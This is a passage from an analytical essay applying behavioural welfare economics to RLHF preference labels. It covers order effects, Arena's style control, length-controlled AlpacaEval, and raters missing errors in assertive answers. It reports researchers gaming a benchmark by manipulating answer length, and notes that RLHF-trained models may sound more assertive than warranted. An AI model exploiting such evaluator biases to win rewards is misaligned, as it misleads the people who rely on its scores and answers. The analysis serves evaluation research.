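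G, the welfare-relevant domain, is a set of such situations. The theory assumes that every finite set of options appears in G under at least one ancillary condition, and that the person always picks something.

To identify ancillary conditions, Bernheim and Rangel's test separates conditions of experience from conditions of choice by asking what would change if a planner decided for the person. A condition of experience, such as a car's color, stays the same. Hunger is another example, since the person will be just as hungry whoever picks the meal. A condition of choice changes, because it refers to the person choosing. If the planner counted it as part of the option, the planner could learn nothing from the person's own choices, since "a car that I chose myself" is no longer on offer.

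The order in which answers are shown is a condition of the choice, since a user of the trained model receives only one answer. The extra keystroke in Copilot Arena does inconvenience its users, but an editor that offers a single completion doesn't require it. The order of items within an answer, however, is part of the option. If an answer recommends three restaurants, the user reads them in the same order no matter who selected the answer.

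One could argue for trusting either order. Raters may read the first answer more carefully, or they may judge the second more accurately because they can compare it with the first. Without evidence for one of these views, choices made under both orders stay in the domain.

### The unambiguous choice relation

With both orders in the domain, the definition of P* is:

x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G that contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

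An option x is better than y, written x P* y, if the person never picks y when x is available. So A P* B if a rater picks A over B in both orders and never picks B from a larger set that contains A. If the rater reverses the choice even once, the pair is left unranked.

P* is acyclic, meaning that its rankings never form a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and a person had to choose from all three. She couldn't pick B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But she has to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for cycles of any length. Acyclicity guarantees that every finite set has at least one option with nothing ranked above it. Without it, an adviser could recommend trading A for C, C for B and B for A, with each trade counted as an improvement.

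Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person picked. Any criterion that ranks x above y when P* doesn't must overrule a choice, because the domain must include a situation in which the person picked y with x available.

Bernheim later reached P* by another route, by listing three requirements for a measure of welfare:

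- It must not run in circles.
- If the person never picks y when x is available, it must rank x above y.
- It must never rank another available option above one that the person picked within the welfare-relevant domain.

Only P* meets all three. The last requirement is the most open to dispute, since people make mistakes. Bernheim answers that an analyst should deal with mistakes earlier, when deciding which choices belong in the domain. Any choice still in the domain has passed that check, and the analyst has no new evidence against it.

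### Ranges instead of single values

Welfare can still be measured when some options are left unranked. Suppose a person will accept as little as $3 for an object under one way of asking but requires at least $5 under another. If neither way of asking led to a mistake, Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to this person, rather than choosing one figure or averaging the two. A policy that provides it for $2 is beneficial and one that provides it for $6 is harmful, but the choices don't establish whether providing it for $4 is beneficial or harmful.

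A range can be narrow even when the ancillary condition strongly affects behavior. Bernheim describes a study he did with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov of 401(k) plans, which American employees use to save for retirement through their employer. Employees who make no decision contribute at a default rate, and changing that rate, for example from 0% to 3% of pay, strongly affects how much employees save. They behave as if opting out were extremely burdensome, although most explanations of this behavior imply that the burden would look very small in another setting, such as when people commit a day in advance.

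The best default depended surprisingly little on whether this apparent cost is real. Only people who opt out incur the cost, and they behave as if it were fairly low, while everyone who acts as if it were enormous stays with the default. The welfare estimates were therefore similar whether the researchers counted the cost in full or mostly ignored it.

The same approach would give a pair of outputs a range of reward differences, with one end estimated from each order of presentation. If the whole range lies above zero, raters favor the same output in both orders. These ranges are in log-odds rather than dollars, however, so they don't measure how much good an output does.

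### Averaging and P* on the same labels

Consider two invented pairs, with many labels for each:

| Pair | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Average | Result of averaging | Majority in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 55% | 62.5% | A is better | A is better |
| C against D | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | C is better | No ranking |

Averaging over the two orders ranks A above B and C above D. The last column uses a majority version of P*, which ranks one answer above another only if raters pick it more often in every order. Most raters pick A over B in both orders, so A still ranks above B. Most pick C over D when C comes first but D over C when C comes second, so that pair stays unranked. Depending on the order, A's reward advantage over B ranges from 0.20 to 0.85, and C's over D ranges from −0.20 to 0.41.

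P* itself ranks neither pair, because raters picked B at least 30% of the time and D at least 40% of the time. When labels are noisy, a rule that ranks one answer above another only if raters never pick the second ranks almost no pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that raters repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. A rater who picks a favored answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have the same retest rate. Ten labels from such a rater would all favor the same answer for only about 11% of pairs.

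The literal rule also gives perverse results when labels are scarce. With one label per pair, nobody has picked the losing answer, so the rule ranks every pair. More labels on the same pairs can only remove rankings, so a developer would appear to know the most about welfare when they had the least data.

Bernheim and Rangel designed P* for one person whose choices vary with identifiable conditions. Pooled labels also vary because raters are sometimes careless and disagree with each other. If P* is applied to the pool, it ranks A above B only if every rater picks A every time. Counting majorities within each order is a reasonable way to allow for the noise, but it overrules the minority.

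Bernheim and Rangel have two objections to following whatever a person chooses most often. Frequency depends on how the analyst counts situations, and people may choose best in a rare situation. The first objection also applies to averaging, because C beats D only if C comes first in more than a third of the comparisons. An equal split between the orders is easy to defend, though, since there is no better reason to favour one order than the other. The second objection applies to both rules, because the 30% who chose B might have been the only raters who checked the facts.

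The majority rule also needs far more data than developers usually have. Distinguishing a true win rate of 45% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 labels in that order. Most pairs in RLHF datasets have at most a few labels, so a developer would have to estimate the order effect from many pairs together. If the order effect b is the same for all pairs, the majority rule ranks two answers only when their rewards differ by more than b.

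This lets us estimate how often the two rules would disagree. If order explains the whole gap in the data from Wang and colleagues, equally good answers would split about 53 to 47. The majority rule would then leave a pair unranked only if its win rate without an order effect would be between 47% and 53%. In Copilot Arena, the range would be 14% to 86%, which probably covers most of the data. These estimates assume that raters all favor the same position. If half favored the first answer and half the second, the data would show no overall order effect but would still contain many reversals.

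### Why pairs are not enough

The proof that P* never runs in a circle depends on offering the person all the options in the circle at once. Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1 shows what can happen without that choice. A person makes these picks:

- from a and b, she picks a
- from b and c, she picks b
- from a and c, she picks c
- from a, b and c, she picks a

If the analyst has only the choices from the three pairs, P* ranks a above b, b above c and c above a, so every option is worse than some other option. Adding the choice from all three options breaks this cycle. The chooser picked a when c was available, so P* no longer ranks c above a. It still ranks a above b and b above c, but it leaves a and c unranked. P* is therefore not transitive, but a is the best of the three because nothing ranks above it.

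RLHF data consist mostly of pairs, so they don't satisfy the assumption behind the proof. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model would assign the same reward to a, b and c, but the choice from all three would give the developer a reason to favor a. Larger sets also prevent cycles in the majority version of P*, because raters choosing among the same three answers can't pick a more often than b, b more often than c, and c more often than a.

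If b is the same for every pair, the order of the options cannot cause circles by itself. Each step up the majority ranking has to raise the reward by more than b, so no series of steps can lead back to where it started. Any circles must then have another cause, such as attention that shifts from one pair to the next.

Choices from triples rule out circles of three answers but not longer ones. Four answers can form a circle that only a choice from all four would break. A developer could avoid collecting choices from every possible set by showing raters the full group only when the pairwise choices form a circle. Some projects already collect similar data. The InstructGPT contractors ranked several outputs at once, and the top output in each ranking is close to a choice from the whole set.

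Larger sets also bring problems, so the choice from the largest set is not necessarily the most trustworthy. Three answers can appear in six orders, compared with two for a pair. If order affects choices from longer lists but not from pairs, Bernheim would keep only the choices from pairs. People may also give up when they have too many options. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavor but takes nothing when offered thirty. They allow that either strawberry or nothing could be best for this person.

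### The statistical case for triples

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) also recommends asking people to pick the best of three answers, but for a different reason. Choices between pairs can't show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another.

Suppose two formal answers are nearly identical and a third is casual. Half of users prefer the formal style, half prefer the casual one, and nobody cares which formal answer they get. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if users' tastes for the three answers were unrelated. The two cases differ only when users choose among all three. The casual answer wins half the time in the first case, because the formal answers divide their supporters, and a third of the time in the second.

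Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a model in which the values people place on answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the values of different answers may be correlated. They prove that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations produce the same win rates for every pair. Best-of-three choices are enough to identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale.

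This argument doesn't depend on Bernheim and Rangel's. In the normal model, the answer with the higher average always wins a majority against the other, so majorities never form a cycle. Triples are useful there because they reveal groups of users with shared tastes. That matters to a developer who can give different users different answers, since someone who liked one formal answer will probably like the other.

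Correlations also affect what ordinary comparisons appear to show. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against the same opponents implied only 60.3%. Across versions of a single model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so less unrelated variation obscures the comparison. A reward model trained on a mixture of near-copies and very different answers might therefore misestimate the size of some differences, although Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

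They also had AI judges choose from menus of three answers. When they pooled choices across prompts, a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer. Within single prompts the shift was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. This gives some support to the theory, but AI judges are a poor substitute for people here because the aim is to find out which tastes people share.

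### Training with unranked outputs

A standard reward model gives every output a number, so it can't leave a pair unranked. One solution is to give C and D the same number. Under the ideal training formula, equal rewards keep the odds between two outputs the same as in the starting model, so training wouldn't favor either.

A tie is a stronger claim than the absence of a ranking, though. Suppose b is 0.3 and three answers have rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The majority rule ranks the best answer above the worst, because their rewards differ by more than b, but it doesn't rank the middle answer against either. If the middle answer tied with both, the best and worst would tie with each other, so giving each answer a single number can't represent this partial ranking.

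Dropping unranked pairs from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because it only replaces weak evidence about those pairs with guesses based on other pairs. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of tasks in which raters' averaged preference was zero. A reward model trained on the remaining tasks will still score both answers in an excluded pair, and it will usually score one higher.

A developer could instead keep a separate reward function for each ancillary condition, and count a change in the language model's outputs as an improvement only if every one of them scores the new outputs higher. Bernheim and Rangel give two assumptions under which P* likewise ranks x above y exactly when the rankings under all the ancillary conditions do. Choices under each condition must follow a consistent ranking, and the domain must include every combination of condition and option set.

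Where the reward functions disagree, the language model could keep its earlier behavior, or the developer could decide on other grounds, such as factual accuracy or cost. Keeping the earlier behavior isn't neutral, because it favors whatever the model did before this round of training, which may not have been anyone's choice either.

### Whether P* ranks too little

A common complaint about P* is that it leaves too much unranked, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that it may rank very little when choices conflict severely. They prove that as choices come closer to those of a consistent person, the options that P* identifies as best come closer to the ones that standard welfare economics would pick, so an analyst loses little by using P* when inconsistencies are minor. Where P* gives no ranking, Bernheim says analysts should admit the limits of the evidence and look for reasons to exclude some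 of the conflicting choices.

This reply is more persuasive for economic policy than for training a language model. A government that can't tell whether a policy helps people can often leave things as they are, but a language model has to produce some answer to every prompt, even when neither of two possible answers is ranked above the other.

An order effect is also a weak reason to leave a pair of answers unranked. When a man chooses a salad on Monday and a burger on Friday, there are serious arguments for both choices. But being shown on the left is no reason to think C is better than D. Each answer comes first in one of the two orders, so if position adds the same advantage to every answer, averaging over the orders cancels its effect on which answer wins. Randomizing the order and estimating its effect is therefore a justified correction, and for most chat data it will produce nearly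 the same rankings as the majority rule.

Averaging over the two orders is less reliable when order affects some answers more than others. For example, a long answer might lose votes when it comes second because the rater is already tired, while a short one is unaffected. Averaging would then leave half of that penalty in the reward. A developer can check for this by estimating the order effect separately for long and short answers. If the effect is as large as in Copilot Arena, it would be better to change the interface so that users look at both options, because no way of combining the votes can recover comparisons that users never made.

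## Adjusting for length and formatting

When people compare two answers, they tend to pick the longer one. To a lesser degree, they also favor lists, headings and bold type. Many evaluators estimate how much these features help an answer and subtract that advantage from its score, using the same kind of regression that corrects for order. But length, unlike order, affects the user of the trained model, so subtracting its effect needs a different justification.

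### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The style correction used by Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that started the site. The ordinary ranking is a Bradley–Terry model in which each AI model has a strength β. Style control adds four terms:

log-odds that model A beats model B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's measure how the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold type. Each starts as a relative difference, (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), which the researchers then rescale so that the coefficients are comparable. An extra 20 tokens (word fragments) gives a much larger relative difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. The adjusted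 leaderboard ranks models by β alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, while an answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins 51%.

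These advantages are small, but many models were close in strength, so the adjustment changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

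On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

In April 2025 Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the regression. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

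As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The search leaderboard has defaulted to the ranking without it since August 2025 because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes from a new type of comparison. One is for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other is for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's competing leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

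### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an AI judge instead of voters. The judge, a version of GPT-4, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because they had found similar biases in people.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the AlpacaEval benchmark was easy to game by changing the length of answers. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when it was told to be concise.

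Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fit this regression, in which m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the prompt:

log-odds that m beats b on x = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x

Here θ is a model's general strength, and φ is how strongly length affects its results. The function tanh levels off, so each additional sentence counts for less. The last term allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline: d_x is the prompt's difficulty, and ψ is how much a model's results depend on it. The researchers then set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts:

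length-controlled win rate = average over x of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Guanaco-13B, a small open model, lost 12 places.

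The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking reflected people's uncorrected votes. The closer match suggests that the AI judge had given length more weight than people did. Correcting a judge to predict people's votes more accurately requires no theory of welfare, but it gives no reason to think that people's own preference for longer answers is a mistake.

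The length-controlled win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports rates from 23% to 29% for a model based on Llama 3 8B, depending on the length of answer requested.

### Removing length from a reward model

A small advantage for length matters more in a reward model than on a leaderboard, because training can amplify it. Suppose a reward model scored an answer 0.249 higher for being one unit longer. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of that answer by about 12. The language model might also start writing answers longer than any the raters compared.

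ODIN, a method from 2024, tries to prevent this. Dubois and colleagues describe it as training a reward model to predict length and reward at the same time and separate the two. The reward model produces two scores from the same internal features and is trained so that their sum predicts which answer raters picked. Training also pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length score and uses the other to train the language model.

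The remaining score may also lose some credit for useful content. If complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, a score with no correlation to length cannot fully reward completeness. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction could also be adapted to reward models. Developers would fit a length term to the comparisons and leave it out of the reward, which would carry the same risk.

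### Subtracting length as preference purification

The style coefficients only describe how votes vary with style. LMSYS goes further and expects the adjusted scores to be "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". This is a case of preference purification. It treats the votes as a distorted record of a better judgement, and the adjusted ranking as how people would have voted without an influence that the analyst considers irrelevant.

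Bernheim and Rangel's test does not support ignoring length, because the user has to read the whole answer no matter who chose it. The same applies to formatting wherever the user's screen displays it. Arena's correction for the left-hand position easily passes the test, even though it uses the same kind of regression term as the adjustments for length and formatting.

Style control estimates the effect of length and then sets it to zero, and economists have purified preferences in much the same way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a method for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The method fits a model of the patient's choices that includes two supposed biases, a distorted response to probabilities and too much weight on losses.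 It then replaces those biases with the values that a consistent chooser would have, and the doctor follows the corrected model.

Infante and colleagues object that such a model only shows that people choose as if they had the odds wrong. The survey questions state the odds, and someone who has just read that a risk is 1% would correctly report that figure. Similarly, a voter who favors longer answers may know which answer is longer and may not have mistaken its length for anything else. Calling the vote an error requires explaining what the voter got wrong.

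### The cafeteria and the inner rational agent

The best-known example of purification is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the example, recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They define this as what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

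Suppose a customer called Joe takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. To follow this advice, the director needs to know what Joe would choose without his limitations. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact, but is otherwise just like Joe. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect SuperReasoner's choice.

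They think a preference could still depend on context after every error is removed. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much better the fruit would be for his health. But no known formula determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health, so his reasoning may not settle which is better overall. He still shares Joe's feelings, including the inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he would break no rule of reasoning by following it.

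If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options regardless of context, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking whenever his reasons did not determine one. The director could not discover that ranking, and it would hardly count as something Joe already preferred.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an inner rational agent, a reasoner inside each person with complete, consistent and context-free preferences, which ordinary psychology distorts before they affect behavior. They see no psychological evidence for one. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by how the display directs his attention and how that attention changes the weight he gives to enjoyment and health. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation.

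The critique allows some corrections. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the prices are confusing, Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, since price ranks the options in a way that doesn't depend on how the customer sees them. Accuracy may similarly rank two answers to a factual question, but there is no obvious equivalent for a short and a long explanation that are both correct.

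Purification is in one way harder to apply to length than to the cafeteria, because a longer answer contains different text, whereas moving a cake doesn't change the cake. A perfect reasoner might have good reasons to care about the difference in text. SuperReasoner is also an odd guide to what a reader needs, because he already knows every published fact and would find most explanations useless at any length.

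### Replies to the critique

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification is one of the critique's targets, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. In his version of the example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that they matter more to Joe than sweets, and so that he really prefers fruit. He also suggests discovering preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. He finds the critique convincing only where it repeats the familiar objections that true preferences are hard to discover and that steering people towards them may fail to respect their autonomy.

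Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "On the Econ within", answer that regret depends on context too. Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on when someone asks. The conflict between how people choose gambles and how they price them shows that no experiment is obviously unbiased either. Their main claim, which is stronger than Hausman allows, is that there is no general reason to think context-free preferences exist, however good the methods for finding them.

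The same disagreement could arise over a user who tells her assistant to be brief but keeps voting for longer answers. One could treat the instruction as her considered view and the votes as lapses, as Hausman does with Joe's binges. But she may want short answers while working and thorough ones when comparing two answers, and neither preference is clearly a mistake.

A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and believes that the choice is up to him, he should also intend to choose fruit. His purified preferences are those he would have if his attitudes met all such requirements but otherwise differed as little as possible from his actual ones. These requirements concern how attitudes relate to each other, however a mind produces them, so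 the defence doesn't need to assume an inner reasoner.

This defence has its own difficulties. Joe could become consistent by giving up the cake or by caring less about his health, and it may be unclear which is the smaller change. His purified preferences are also hypothetical, so a defender has to explain why they bear on his actual welfare. A possible answer is that they are evidence of what is good for him, even if his welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them.

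Structural rationality is a better basis for purifying preferences than an appeal to regret, but it gives little support to style control. A preference for longer answers is inconsistent only when combined with other attitudes, such as an intention to finish reading within a minute, and votes do not record those attitudes.

An analyst can also accept that true preferences sometimes depend on context and still correct some choices, but then has to find out why context matters in each case. The director can reasonably correct for Joe taking the cake because it hides the fruit, but there may be nothing to correct if seeing the cake makes him care more about enjoyment.

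Arena's results suggest that a general adjustment for tone would be wrong for some votes. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer.

### The impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, ask whether any general method could recover true preferences from inconsistent choices. They identify four axioms behind the different ways in which economists define welfare. In plain terms, these are:

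- Normative individualism: a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person.
- Behavioural context-independence: people's choices do not depend on context.
- Normative context-independence: the preferences that count for welfare do not depend on context.
- Consumer sovereignty: people's choices reveal the preferences that count for welfare.

Standard economics can accept all four axioms. Behavioral economics rejects the claim that choices do not depend on context, so normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty conflict. If choices reveal the preferences that count, and those preferences are the same in every context, then choices should be the same in every context too. Because they are not, an economist has to give up one of these two axioms.

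Purification keeps the axiom of normative context-independence and overrules some choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this axiom is hard to justify once behavior depends on context, and conclude that a general method for inferring true preferences might be impossible. Their conclusion still allows correcting particular choices when there is evidence of a specific mistake. Correcting for length on this basis requires finding out why people pick longer answers.

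### Why people might pick longer answers

People may value length and formatting. A student may want every step of a proof, and someone comparing phones may find a list easier to scan than a paragraph. In such cases, a score that subtracts the effect of length or formatting leaves out part of what makes the answer good.

Length may instead be a misleading sign of quality. A rater who can't check the facts may assume that a longer answer took more care or is more likely to be right. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. This result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a very short answer may be useless while a small factual error may do little harm. If raters do misread length, their choice is a characterization failure, and correcting for length is easier to defend.

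Length may instead sway the rater's choice despite being irrelevant. A large block of text may attract attention, as the cake at the front of the counter does, without the rater taking its length as evidence of anything.

These explanations predict different results in experiments:

| Test | People value length | Length is a misleading sign | Length is an irrelevant pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show raters a fact-check of both answers | Effect remains | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
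| Show both answers in windows of equal size, with scrolling | Effect remains | Effect mostly remains | Effect shrinks |
| Let users set the length of answers to their own questions and change it after using them | They keep longer answers | They shorten answers once they see that length doesn't bring accuracy | They often choose shorter answers |

The window test is especially useful because it avoids much of the dispute about purification. The size of the window in a voting interface is an ancillary condition, since it doesn't change the answer that a user of the trained model receives. If changing the window size reverses people's choices, the developer has reason to distrust the effect of length on choices made in that interface, without having to claim that length never matters.

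No single test is decisive. For example, a fact-check might shorten the time raters spend reading and so change how much they notice. Several explanations may also be true at once, or different ones may hold for different users and prompts.

Asking users to state a length would remove some of the uncertainty. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts leave the expected length unclear, and recommends evaluating models on prompts that specify one. If a user asks for no more than 100 words, raters don't have to guess whether a 400-word answer is thorough or too long.

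### What a regression coefficient cannot show

Votes alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the effect of length is the sum of four parts:

γ = v + s + p + c

Here v is the value that people place on length itself, s is its effect as a misleading sign, and p is its irrelevant influence. The last part, c, comes from useful content that the regression does not measure and tends to make answers longer. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and better.

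The regression estimates only the total, which was 0.249 in Chatbot Arena. People might value length itself by that amount (v = 0.249), with the other parts zero. Or they might dislike reading longer answers (v = −0.1) but strongly associate length with accuracy (s = 0.349). Both cases predict the same probability for every vote, so collecting more votes would not help distinguish them. The right correction would be zero in the first case and 0.349 in the second, where subtracting 0.249 would remove too little.

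Adding features to the regression may reduce c, but it won't separate the other parts. It can also change the estimates considerably. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting and 0.031 when it also adjusted for length. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so each coefficient depends on which other features the analyst included.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and proposes randomized trials. A trial that varied length without changing the content would remove c, but v, s and p would still be mixed together. Such a trial is also hard to design, because asking a model for more detail changes what it writes. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for detailed answers, its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. Either the correction left some of the judge's bias in place or the extra detail made the answers better.

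Dubois and colleagues also tested a deliberate attempt to cheat. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to shortness instead of missing content. Penalizing large length coefficients lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The same error can occur on a smaller scale without any cheating, whenever a model's shorter answers leave out something useful.

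### Which adjustments are justified

Adjusting an AI judge to agree better with people is justified when the aim is to predict people's votes, and developers can test whether the adjustment works. Style control on a leaderboard is also justified, as long as nobody presents the result as people's true preferences. Infante and colleagues recommend this more modest approach, which they call regularisation, meaning that untidy data are simplified to fit a useful model. For example, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a job seeker with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives.

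A style-controlled ranking estimates which models would win if their answers matched in length and formatting. This is useful to developers, who can often change a model's style with an instruction but can't improve its accuracy as easily. Someone choosing a chatbot to use as is may learn more from the uncorrected ranking, because they will get its answers at their actual length. Arena publishes both rankings, which serves both groups.

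Reward models are harder to correct because the language model usually trains on a single reward, so the developer has to decide how much of the length effect to keep. Removing all of it would require evidence that none of it reflects useful content or value to users. A better correction would remove only the part that disappears when raters see a fact-check or when the interface stops making longer answers more prominent. Developers who can't run such tests can at least stop the reward from rising with length beyond the longest answers that raters compared, since the data contain no evidence that people want anything longer.

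## Raters who lack the facts

Raters often can't tell which of two answers is correct, so they may pick a confident one without noticing that it is wrong. Bernheim calls this a characterization failure, meaning that someone chooses while mistaken about what the options are or what they lead to. Such a failure gives a developer a better reason to overrule a label than the length of the chosen answer does, because evidence can show what the rater got wrong.

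### Confident answers that are wrong

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find in it. They told five chat models to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowd workers marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

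| Tone requested | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked at most about 60 answers per tone and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

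The crowd workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair no matter how carefully they checked.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate test with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this last finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

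Subtracting the effect of assertiveness, as Arena does with length, would penalize confident answers even when they are right, and users benefit from knowing when an answer is reliable. A developer would do better to find out what raters would choose if they knew the facts.

### Means and ends

Norma picked a yellow box over a red box of apples because she thought the yellow one held bananas, but it held pears. Bernheim calls her choice of box an indirect judgement, because the boxes matter to her only for what is inside. Her ranking of the fruits is a direct judgement, because it concerns what she wants for its own sake.

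Only the indirect judgement can be wrong about the facts, and anyone can check it by opening the box. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst may think she should prefer pears, but opening the boxes could not show that the analyst is right.

If Norma wants fruit only for the pleasure of eating it, her choice of fruit is also an indirect judgement, and she could be wrong about how much she will enjoy a pear. Bernheim would still defer to her if she has eaten enough pears to know.

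Most judgements about AI answers are indirect. A parent who asks how to treat a child's fever wants the child to get better, and whether the advice will help is a factual question that a rater can get wrong. Whether faster relief is worth some drowsiness depends partly on what the parent cares about, so a rater who answers differently may simply disagree with the parent. Giving raters more facts can correct their mistakes, but it doesn't entitle them to decide the parent's priorities.

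### Finding mistakes without assuming preferences

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences. This is circular, because they also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box containing pears on Monday and a red box containing apples on Tuesday. An analyst who assumes she prefers apples will call Monday's choice a mistake, and one who assumes she prefers pears will call Tuesday's choice a mistake. Each can then cite the remaining choice as confirmation.

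Bernheim avoids this by defining a mistake without mentioning true preferences. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- The person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them.
- The person would choose a different available option in a setting without that misunderstanding.

The second condition matters because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma turned out to like pears more than apples, the yellow box would have been the better choice even though she expected bananas.

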